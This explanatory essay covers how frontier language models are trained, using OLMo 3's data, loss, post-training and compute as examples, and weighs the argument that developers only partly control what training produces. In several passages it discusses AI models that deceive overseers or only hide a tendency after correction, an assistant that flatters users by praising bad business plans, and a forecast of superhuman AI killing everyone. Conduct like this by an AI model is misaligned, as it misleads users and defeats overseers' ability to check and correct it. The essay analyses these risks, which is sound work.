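# How Training Scale and Data Shape Frontier Language Models, and How Far Developers Can Control the Result

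## How a frontier language model is made, and what its developers choose

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. Examples include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, as well as many smaller ones. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time and is usually trained with more computation than its predecessors. Every model consists of a design written by people and a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, set by a long automatic procedure called training. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the program predicts text well. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

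Engineers know how to run this procedure far better than anyone can explain its results. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of the theory of these systems, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) write that researchers must still treat them largely as "black boxes". Commercial developers also seldom publish all the elements of a model and its training (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*). The best material for an outsider therefore comes from open projects, above all OLMo 3, a pair of models from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) released the data, the code and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. OLMo 3 is not a frontier model. Its two versions have 7 billion and 32 billion weights, while the largest models have over a trillion. It shows the order of the work and the kinds of decision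 involved, but is a much weaker guide to the quantities at a frontier company.

### One sentence through training

Before a language model can use text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. OLMo 3's list has roughly 100,000 entries. The sentence "The kettle began to whistle." might be cut into "The", "kettle", "began", "to", "whistle" and the full stop.

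For each token, the model looks up a vector, an ordered row of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion version and 5,120 in the larger one. These vectors then pass through a stack of 32 or 64 layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes in information from earlier positions, so the vector at "to" can include information from "kettle". A feed-forward step then transforms each vector on its own. Each step adds its result to the vector that came in, so the last layer outputs the original vector plus everything the steps added.

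The numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. The model computes them anew for each text, whereas its weights change only during training.

After the last layer, the model compares the vector at "to" with a vector for each entry in the token list. That gives every candidate token $j$ a score $z_j$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

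Suppose "whistle" gets a probability of 0.02. The loss at this position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next: $-\ln 0.02$, about 3.9. With a probability of 0.5 the loss would have been 0.69, and with certainty it would have been zero. A model that spread its bets evenly over 100,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11.5, which is roughly where training starts. The model makes a prediction like this at every position in the text, and the training program always supplies the true next token, whatever the model had guessed. The quantity that training reduces is the average over all $N$ predictions, where $\theta$ stands for the weights:

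$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1};\theta)$$

Researchers often report the perplexity, $e^{L}$, instead of the loss $L$. A loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

Gradient descent does the adjusting. For every weight, the training program calculates how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly (its gradient) and then moves the weight a little way in the opposite direction:

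$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

The step size $\eta$ is the learning rate. If a weight is 0.31, its gradient is 0.02 and the learning rate is 0.0003, the weight moves to 0.309994. In practice, training software also rescales each change according to that weight's recent gradients, but the principle is the same. The software updates billions of weights at once, and nobody chooses the individual changes.

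The kettle sentence is always processed in a batch with other text. In the smaller OLMo 3, each step averages the loss over 4,194,304 tokens, so this sentence supplies little more than a millionth of the signal. At that batch size, the 5.93 trillion tokens of the first training stage make about 1.4 million steps. The "trillions" in accounts of training refer to tokens, not updates. Because every text passes through the same weights, a step that makes "whistle" more likely after "The kettle began to" also very slightly changes the model's predictions for other sentences.

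### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining runs the loop just described over a very large amount of text. For OLMo 3, it took more than 90 per cent of the computation used to make the base model. About 76 per cent of its pretraining tokens came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, nearly 14 per cent from academic PDFs and 7 per cent from computer code. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks made up 0.04 per cent. After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions. It may well respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

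In midtraining the objective stays the same but the data change. The OLMo team used 100 billion tokens, well over half of them synthetic text, much of it written by other models: maths problems, code, question-and-answer pairs, instructions with responses, and worked reasoning. One source was made by having a model invent a hundred problems similar to each of the 7,500 in the training set of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The smaller model's combined maths score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 after training on less than 2 per cent more tokens. This rise overstates what the new data taught the model, because some of the text resembles the tests and because the learning rate falls to zero in this stage, which tends to raise scores whatever the data. Still, Ettinger and colleagues compared many of the candidate sources with the same amount of ordinary web text, and several improved the model more. A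 short extra stage then taught the model to handle passages of up to 65,000 tokens instead of 8,000, and the maths score fell to 54.4.

The model at this stage is the base model. Post-training turns it into an assistant. OLMo 3 Think, the reasoning version of OLMo 3, went through three rounds of post-training.

In supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 first learned to reproduce about 2.25 million example responses, most of them from other companies' models, using the ordinary next-token loss. Preference tuning then used 200,000 prompts, each paired with one response from a strong model and one from a far weaker model of the same family. This training raised the probability of the better response relative to the worse. The team had found that imitating more of the strong model's responses made OLMo 3 worse, but training on the contrast between better and worse responses still improved it.

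Reinforcement learning came last, on about 105,000 prompts. Here the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a scoring procedure gives each a reward. For mathematics, a program checks the result against a known answer and returns 1 or 0. For code, the program runs tests. For instructions with checkable constraints, such as a word limit, small functions do the checking, and for open conversation another language model awards a mark between 0 and 1. What drives the update is each answer's advantage, its reward minus the group's average:

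$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

If two of four answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the software discards the group.

Some stages use far more text than others. The table compares OLMo 3 with SmolLM3, a smaller open model from the company Hugging Face. The SmolLM3 counts and the post-training count for OLMo 3 come from a compilation in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

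| Stage | OLMo 3, 7 billion weights | OLMo 3, 32 billion weights | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | 5.5 trillion | 8 trillion |
| Midtraining | 100 billion | 100 billion, run twice | 3.2 trillion, including long passages |
| Long-passage extension | 50 billion | 100 billion | included above |
| Post-training | 45 billion for the whole family | 45 billion for the whole family | 37.5 billion |

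Post-training accounts for less than 1 per cent of the tokens in both projects, but this share is a poor measure of reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning the model generates its own training text, and OLMo 3 Think's answers average more than 10,000 tokens each. The boundary between pretraining and midtraining is loose, as with SmolLM3's 3.2 trillion tokens.

### What developers set, and what they leave to training

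The most visible decision is the architecture, which includes the number of layers, the length of the vectors and how far back attention can reach. In three out of every four OLMo 3 layers, a token can attend only to the 4,096 tokens before it. Developers also choose the tokenizer, the objective at each stage, the number of steps, the batch size and how the learning rate rises and falls. In post-training they choose the examples, the preference pairs and the rules for assigning rewards.

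Most of the work goes into preparing the data. The OLMo team began with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam, length, repetition and language cut these to about 39 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. To decide how much of each kind of text to use, the team trained many tiny models of 30 million weights, each on a different mixture. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts test results from the mixture, and picked the mixture with the best prediction. This mixture had a larger share of science, mathematics and software than the web naturally has. When the team used tests that emphasised coding or general questions instead, the procedure produced a different mixture, better suited to those tests.

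Other groups have tried to write such relationships down as laws. In one that Gan and colleagues describe, the loss on text of type $i$ depends on the shares $r_j$ of each kind of training data:

$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\, r_j\Big)$$

The constants come from small training runs. $c_i$ is a floor that no change of mixture can get below, and $t_{ij}$ expresses how much data of kind $j$ helps or hurts on text of type $i$. All these methods assume that results from small models carry over to large ones, and in particular that the better of two mixtures at small scale is also better at large scale. Ettinger and colleagues tested their web mixture on models with a billion weights, where it improved the average result but worsened results on 13 of 54 tasks. The largest model they then trained with it was 32 times bigger.

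No item on this list sets the value of an individual weight. The design specifies the shape of the grid of numbers in layer 17, for example, but not the numbers themselves or what a row of them represents, if anything. Developers do sometimes change finished weights directly. The OLMo team ran midtraining twice on the larger model, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the two results weight by weight. This didn't require knowing what any single weight does.

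### Capabilities, dispositions and representations

People who say that training "determines what is inside the model" can mean several things, and the evidence differs for each.

Knowledge and capabilities are what a model can state or do when asked in a suitable way, such as naming the capital of Mongolia, multiplying fractions or finding a bug. Tests measure them imperfectly, since a model may fail only because the question was badly worded.

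Dispositions are stable tendencies to do some of the things a model could do rather than others. A model may have the capability to write a fraudulent email but a disposition to refuse nearly every time. The OLMo 3 team made two assistants with different dispositions from one base model. OLMo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, while OLMo 3 Instruct, trained partly on data chosen to favour brevity, answers straight away. Some work on dispositions is much more fine-grained. For example, the fine-tuning set for OLMo 3 Think contains 290 prompts about the model's own identity, and the team deleted borrowed responses that mentioned other developers or reflected Chinese political values, since most of the borrowed responses came from Chinese models. To measure a disposition, researchers have to sample a model's behaviour across many situations and count how often the tendency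 appears.

Representations are the patterns of internal activity that a model uses to encode something. Two models could give identical answers but encode the subject quite differently, so researchers can learn little about representations from test scores and have to look at the internal activity itself.

A common way of describing representations uses features. A feature is a single property that the model keeps track of, such as "this word is plural" or "this passage is in French", and researchers often model it as a direction in activation space, the space in which each activation vector is a point. Imagine a model whose vectors have only two numbers. Let the direction $h = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ stand for heat and the direction $m = (-0.8,\ 0.6)$, at right angles to it, for metal. Both have length one. At the word "kettle" the model might produce two units of heat and one of metal:

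$$2h + m = (1.2 - 0.8,\ \ 1.6 + 0.6) = (0.4,\ 2.2)$$

Multiplying the vector by $h$, entry by entry, and adding the products recovers the heat value: $0.4 \times 0.6 + 2.2 \times 0.8 = 2$. The same operation with $m$ gives 1 for metal. Heat and metal are each encoded in the combination of the two numbers, so reading the numbers one at a time tells an observer little. Adding another unit of $h$ moves the point to (1.0, 3.0), which raises the heat reading to 3 and leaves the metal reading at 1.

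The numbers and labels in this example are invented. In a real model nobody supplies the directions, and researchers have to find out by experiment how many properties fit this description. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, and a space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096. A model that tracks more properties than it has dimensions must therefore let some directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

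## The argument that models are grown rather than built

Because training sets a model's weights and no person does, several writers conclude that developers have only limited control over what they make. The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concerns a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, which they expect would kill everyone if anybody built it with current methods. That forecast rests on much besides the way today's models come into being, but it starts there, in a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted", which the authors extend in their online *Resources for Chapter 2*. With numbered premises, the argument runs:

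1. Developers choose the training procedure and the data, not the weights that result.
2. Scale and data fix properties inside the model that nobody can specify in advance.
3. Present methods cannot read those properties well enough.
4. What people cannot read, they cannot dependably change.

Therefore, developers' control over a frontier model is limited.

### The case for each premise

In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, one of those online pages, Yudkowsky and Soares separate the code that engineers write from the model it produces, noting that "the part that is readable, intelligible code is not the AI itself". The code adjusts the numbers that make up the model. Engineers learn by experiment which changes to the code give more capable models, and almost none of them ever look at the numbers. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports the book's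 comparison with parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will translate into behaviour. Few people dispute this premise, and the OLMo 3 project supports it. On its own, though, it shows very little about whether developers can control the result, since a baker can get the bread he wants without choosing the position of a single bubble.

Developers have supported the claim about unspecifiable properties. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that making a model is a bit like growing a plant. The grower picks the species and supplies water, sunlight and a trellis, which roughly determine where the plant grows but not its exact shape. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point to capabilities that researchers fail to predict from the objective, data and architecture alone,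 such as step-by-step mathematical reasoning, which nothing in next-token prediction explicitly encourages. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and compare training with evolution, which gave peacocks their enormous tails. They argue that evolution, run again in very similar circumstances, would produce something wildly different. How much developers can predict from scale and data is an empirical question.

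Yudkowsky and Soares support the premise about reading with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* they write that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained the full meaning of every number in it and predicted with some confidence what changing one would do. Nobody can do this for a language model. Keller and Eisenmann explain the gap using David Marr's three levels for understanding any system that processes information: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses and the physical machinery that runs it. A language model's engineers understand the chips and can write out every multiplication. They also chose the training objective, though knowing it reveals less than expected about what the model can do. But they lack an account of the procedure that the trained weights carry out.

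Yudkowsky's favourite success shows how far the field has to go. A small model from Meta answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had catalogued which kinds of text most strongly activated each position in the model's activations. Some of the positions most active on this question had previously responded to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the work but notes that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. He and Soares guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be, though these are impressions from about early 2025.

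The premise applies only to present methods. Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably" to the question of whether people could in principle understand intelligence. Amodei agrees with them about the present state of knowledge but disagrees about the prospects. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years.

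The argument relies most on the step from reading models to changing them, which is also its least supported step. Yudkowsky and Soares treat understanding as necessary for full control ("Lack of understanding constrains engineering") but not sufficient, since reading a mind does not by itself let anyone rearrange it. But developers already change models without reading them whenever they do post-training. Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, counts anaesthesia among the things people understand less well than a toaster oven, yet anaesthetists reliably put patients under and bring them round.

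The premise therefore depends on the word "dependably". Anaesthetists can rely on the records of a great many similar patients, but a developer wants a change in a model to hold in situations that no test covered, including ones where the model's behaviour is a poor guide. Amodei gives the example of deception, where testing a model by talking to it is like trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. If a model stops giving deceptive answers after correction, the developer can't tell from the answers alone whether the tendency is gone or just no longer shows. This difficulty mostly disappears for faults that are plain in the output, such as bad arithmetic.

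### What "determine" and "control" can mean

The two sides disagree about whether data and scale determine a model. Suppose a developer trains an assistant five times on one recipe, changing only the seed, which sets the random starting point and the order of the data. The developer measures how often each assistant praises a bad business plan, then adds examples of frank criticism to the recipe and trains five more.

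| Recipe | Bad plans praised in each of five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58, 61, 60, 63, 58 per cent | 60 per cent |
| With examples of criticism | 14, 17, 15, 13, 16 per cent | 15 per cent |

Write $R$ for the recipe, $s$ for the seed, $f(R,s)$ for the resulting model and $q$ for the property of interest. The recipe can determine three different things:

- It can fix an average, $\bar q(R) = \mathbb{E}_s\,[\,q(f(R,s))\,]$, with individual runs close to it. Here the original recipe gives about 60 per cent.
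- It can make a difference if changed, so that $\bar q(R') \neq \bar q(R)$. Here the added examples bring the figure down by 45 points.
- It can fix each detail, so that $q(f(R,s))$ is the same for every $s$. Here it does not: one run may praise a plan for an umbrella shop in the desert and the next run may not.

If a developer fixes the random seed, the data order and how the computer rounds numbers, training can produce only one set of weights. The developer's choices then fully determine the model, but the developer still cannot predict the weights without running the training.

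The word "control" is just as loose. Developers exercise one kind of control when they choose the data, the objective and the amount of computation. This requires knowing how those choices affect results on average, which developers can estimate from smaller runs. They exercise another kind when they correct a finished model with further training, instructions or direct changes to its internals, which requires some way of checking that the correction worked. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) argues for intervening during training instead of patching the model afterwards, an approach that falls between the two.

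A developer can also decline to release the model. This leaves the model unchanged, but nobody has to understand or repair the fault. The developer only has to notice a problem in time, or treat the absence of good evidence as a reason to wait. This option has practical limits. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that passing tests on an AI weak enough to test safely would give little assurance about one that could kill everyone, because the two are not in the same situation. Kraus replies that they don't make clear why they expect such a sharp break between weaker and stronger systems.

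When these meanings are mixed together, the argument can go wrong even if no single sentence looks false. For example, someone might argue that nobody chose the weights that make the assistant in the first row of the table flatter people, so its developer did not determine whether it flatters, and therefore cannot control whether it does. The first claim is true, but it is about details. The second is false, because the table shows that a different recipe would have made a difference. The third is false for all three kinds of control, because the developer can change the recipe, retrain the finished model or keep it off the market.

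A narrower claim still holds, because even after the change the model praises 15 per cent of bad plans, and the developer cannot predict which ones. The developer may accept that for business plans. If the remaining failures were instructions for making a weapon, a low average rate would not be very reassuring, and the limits on the developer's control would matter a good deal.

People also make the opposite mistake, concluding that because developers choose the inputs, they know the details. Yudkowsky and Soares describe experts who go on television to say that science must understand AI, since scientists built it. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any researcher in the field should have known this was false,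 and one of the firm's partners later conceded the point.

### Objections to the growth metaphor, and replies

Trott has used a version of the metaphor himself but has reservations about it. He likes that the verb "grow" works both ways: plants grow, and people grow plants. It leaves room for human agency without implying that the gardener directs the growth itself. But he objects that the word doesn't convey what people fail to understand, or why. Engineers know what a model is trained to do, how each weight changes and, afterwards, the value of every weight. According to Trott, nobody has a thorough account of which by-products to expect from learning to predict text, and nobody knows how the final weights produce most of the behaviour. He would rather say that plainly. Doing so also avoids a false suggestion in the metaphor, since a developer can copy, inspect and alter every number in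 a model, while a gardener cannot read the state of every cell in a plant.

*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, from Timothy Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, takes the metaphor more seriously than its originators do. It accepts that developers cannot fully predict what they grow, but extends the point to living things, wars and elections. If some systems cannot be predicted, however intelligent the predictor, a superintelligent AI would face the same limit. This is an objection to the book's forecast, and it does not dispute the claim that developers cannot fully predict their models.

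Another criticism is that the alternatives to current models may be no easier to interpret. Yudkowsky has often described modern AI as "giant inscrutable matrices", large grids of numbers that nobody can interpret, implying that researchers should have built something else. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* responds that every generally intelligent system known so far, including brains, consists of a huge number of simple connected units, so this structure may be unavoidable. Among such systems, matrices in a digital computer are about the easiest to study. They run in step and can be copied exactly, whereas neurons fire at irregular times and even the strength of their connections is hard to measure. Any system that predicts human writing as well as GPT-4 must also encode a great deal about the world, so it would be hard to interpret in any form. The essay concedes that none of this makes the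 matrices easier to read. Its argument weakens the case for switching to another design but does not challenge the premise that present methods fall short.

A capable AI would be hard to understand whether programmers wrote in its knowledge by hand or had it learn. An AI that talks sensibly about cars must somewhere contain the fact that tyres are usually black. If programmers write in such facts by hand, they must also write in exceptions, such as muddy tyres, and the program soon becomes too long for anyone to grasp. If they write a learning procedure instead, it may be short and clear, as the one behind OpenAI's GPT-3 was. But people still call GPT-3's 175 billion weights inscrutable, and a diagram with 175 billion arrows would be no easier to understand.

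One decent reply comes from software security. Engineers who need a guarantee about a program restrict how they write it, rather than trying to prove things about an arbitrary program later. It is easy to write a program that will certainly stop, but nobody can say whether some programs found on the internet ever will. A learning procedure might similarly store what it learns in a format that people can inspect. Perhaps not all of it would need to be legible, as long as people could read and set the system's goals. Current language models don't keep goals separate, because the same weights hold both their knowledge and whatever guides their choices. Even if they did, a goal such as kindness would have to refer to the model's learned concept of kindness, which might differ from ours.

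The comparison with evolution can be challenged more directly. Yudkowsky and Soares note that evolution favoured survival and reproduction but produced humans who crave ice cream, and they expect training for helpfulness to go astray similarly. But evolution acted on genes, which set up how a brain learns, and had almost no direct influence on what any person learned. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, where the learning is stored. A person raised among supermarkets is also a new learner in new surroundings, while a released model is the same trained system facing new inputs, so one would expect it to drift less. Kraus adds that no engineer oversaw evolution, paused it to check progress or introduced clever test cases.

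On this view, the ice cream example shows only that a learner does more of whatever earned it a reward, so developers should not reward what they don't want. This is hard because the reward often comes from another trained model, and nobody knows exactly what that model rewards.

Critics of the evolution comparison also point to the content of the data. Developers can most easily instil behaviour that appears often in the training text, and human writing contains many people acting on human values. Yudkowsky and Soares grant in one of their online answers that human data makes human concepts more salient to a model, "but this doesn't help much". They give a reason in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* People predict an angry friend partly by letting themselves feel a little angry, which works because all human brains share a basic structure. A network doesn't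 start with that structure, so its best method of predicting anger may involve nothing like anger. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book depends on theory, parable and analogy where a reader would expect evidence. The complaint is fair here, because this argument only reasons about what training could produce.

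## Energy, compute and data: what scale consists of

The argument's second premise concerns scale, which covers electricity, time on computer chips, arithmetic, weights and text. Engineers can convert each of these quantities into the next at rough but usable rates.

### From electricity to tokens

Developers count chip time in H100-hours, where one H100-hour is one H100 running for one hour. The H100 is an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit), a processor that does many multiplications at once. Analysts convert other chips to H100 equivalents by comparing their top speeds.

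One of the fullest public calculations for a frontier model covers Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to running 100,000 H100 chips nonstop for 102 days. An H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts at full power, so the chips alone would have used up to 172 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

The chips aren't the only things that use electricity. Network switches and other hardware raise the total by a factor of 2.03, and cooling and power conversion raise it by another 1.2. On the other hand, average draw during training is only about three quarters of the peak:

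$$246 \text{ million h} \times 0.7 \text{ kW} \times 2.03 \times 1.2 \times 0.75 \approx 315 \text{ GWh}$$

Epoch AI published a figure of 310 GWh. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) compares this to all the energy a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year.

The number of chip-hours is the least certain figure in the calculation. Epoch AI estimated it from what was known about Grok 3, the previous model, and from assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up since. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and that the uncertainty is significant. The electricity estimate is proportional to the chip-hours, so if the true figure were 150 million hours, the electricity would come to about 190 GWh.

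The overhead factors look firmer. For newer Nvidia systems, Epoch AI multiplies 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for other computing equipment and 1.4 for the building. The product is 2.44, the same as 2.03 times 1.2. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, allows a rough check of the watts per chip. It puts the peak capacity of xAI's Memphis data centre at about 150 megawatts when it held 100,000 H100s. Running at three quarters of that for 102 days would use about 275 GWh. This check does not reduce the uncertainty in the chip-hours.

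The next conversion turns chip-hours into FLOP, the individual additions and multiplications:

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{chip-hours} \times 3600 \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on less precise 8-bit ones. Training runs achieve only a share of that peak, called utilisation, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At those rates, Grok 4's chip-hours would give between 1.3 × 10²⁶ and 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP with 16-bit numbers. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate of about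 5 × 10²⁶. Both figures could be right if xAI kept its chips unusually busy or did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Otherwise, one of them is off by a factor of about two or more.

The last conversion is a rule of thumb for pretraining:

$$\text{FLOP} \approx 6 \times \text{weights} \times \text{tokens}$$

To process one token, a model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating the gradients takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per weight per token. For the larger OLMo 3, with 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens, that is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 500 times less than the estimate for Grok 4. If a model uses only a fraction of its weights on each token, only that fraction counts. The rule also fits reinforcement learning poorly, because the model must first generate the text it trains on.

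With 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining compute, a developer could train a model with one trillion weights on 83 trillion tokens, or one with five trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens. Both runs would use about the same amount of electricity. Replacing all the mathematics in the data with the same number of tokens of recipes wouldn't change the electricity use either, because a token takes the same compute to process whatever its content. But the model trained on recipes would know very different things from the one trained on mathematics, so the energy used in training doesn't determine what a model learns.

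### What a gigawatt-hour buys

The amount of arithmetic a gigawatt-hour can power also keeps rising. Nvidia's B200 does about 62 per cent more arithmetic per unit of energy than its predecessor, the H100, according to the chips' specifications. EPRI reports that energy efficiency has improved by about 40 per cent a year among nine widely used AI chips, and by 26 per cent a year in a larger, less selective set. Better software also helps. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that in the latest round of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, AMD got about 20 per cent more performance out of unchanged hardware and Nvidia between 20 and 85 per cent more.

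Better training methods also increase what a model gains from each operation. EPRI cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that these methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. If that rate and the 40 per cent annual gain in chip efficiency both held for two years, a gigawatt-hour at the end would achieve as much as nearly 18 at the start. Both rates are averages, and individual models and chips vary considerably around them. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute.

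A language model can be more capable than an earlier one without using more training compute. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did better than GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search, but probably took less compute to train. OpenAI had previously used roughly 100 times more training compute with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. OpenAI has not published the compute figures for the two models, so the comparison is an estimate from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which calls it very likely.

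The explanation is post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more reinforcement learning effectively, producing models that reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI illustrates the effect with round numbers. GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

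According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because this would have needed more experiments and more high-quality post-training data than it had time for under heavy competitive pressure. Epoch AI also notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more and did not clearly beat the best of them.

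Compute still matters. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would go back to using more of it, and in September 2026 OpenAI said it had built GPT-6 Astra on its largest training run so far, with more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Companies have tended to use efficiency gains to build larger models. For the argument about control, though, total compute matters less than how the developer uses it, and two models trained with the same amount of energy may have little else in common.

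Data quality is harder to measure as a yearly rate. The jump in OLMo 3's maths score after midtraining suggests that a small amount of well-chosen text can improve a model substantially, although part of that jump had other causes.

### Where the compute goes

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the shift since then towards reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model. In Epoch AI's illustration, the ratio of pretraining to post-training compute had already dropped to ten to one. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that developers were able to scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace it would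 soon use as much compute as pretraining, and Epoch AI did not expect the pace to last much more than a year.

Frontier companies seldom disclose the current split, which is also hard to define. When a large model generates training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the compute used to train the large model should count towards the small one. The split also depends on whether it is measured in chip-hours or FLOP, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Denain and Wu put its utilisation at 5 to 20 per cent in one place and 1 to 10 per cent in another, both well below their figures for pretraining.

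Experiments are the largest item in the one frontier company's budget for which there is a good estimate. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the cost of the final runs that produced their released models:

| Company | Compute spending on R&D | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
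| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |

MiniMax and Z.ai are smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. MiniMax's share is very uncertain because a single video model accounts for about 40 per cent of its estimated training cost. At all three companies, the rest went to experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

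Epoch AI has also said that AI's total power demand is split about equally among training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users). This split is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure unless its "training" share includes large runs for models that companies never released.

Experiments matter more for control than their place in the accounts suggests, because developers use many of them to learn what a choice does before committing to it in the expensive final run. A company that spends ten times as much on research compute as on its final runs is partly paying to make the results of those runs more predictable.

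### How fast the power is growing

A power plant has to supply a training run with power, the rate of energy use, and this has more than doubled each year. GPT-4 trained on a cluster drawing 22 megawatts, and by 2025 the largest runs were drawing 100 to 150. EPRI derives the growth rate from three trends. Training compute grows about fourfold a year, but runs also get 26 per cent longer, which spreads the work out, and chips get 40 per cent more efficient:

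$$\frac{4}{1.26 \times 1.4} \approx 2.27$$

Training runs now often last more than 100 days, and companies are reluctant to wait much longer for a result. Epoch AI therefore expects durations to grow more slowly, which would make power demand grow faster, by 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. On that forecast, the largest individual runs will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. This range does not account for limits on how much electricity utilities and on-site plants can supply, and the researchers say the upper end in particular may not be feasible. Developers might also accept slower growth in compute instead of building larger clusters.

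Ostrovsky wrote in July 2026 that the power needed to train a frontier model had kept roughly doubling each year and could reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, more than the largest power plant in the United States can generate. He expects companies to link several data centres by fibre-optic cable if necessary. According to a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for computing power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, a growth rate of about 2.3 times a year.

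Colossus 2, the newer Memphis site of xAI (now SpaceXAI), held 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 440,000 GB300s in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*. Servers with that many chips would draw about a gigawatt, based on the wattages per chip in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A site's capacity is only a loose guide to the size of a training run, because companies also use their chips for other work. Musk, for example, has rented the older Colossus site to Anthropic for inference.

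### The price of running it twice

Energy and cost do limit control in one respect, because they limit how often developers can repeat a training run. To find out what a single ingredient does, developers train the model with and without it, keep everything else the same, and repeat both versions several times to average out the effect of the random seed. The hypothetical comparison of two assistant recipes needed ten runs, five for each recipe.

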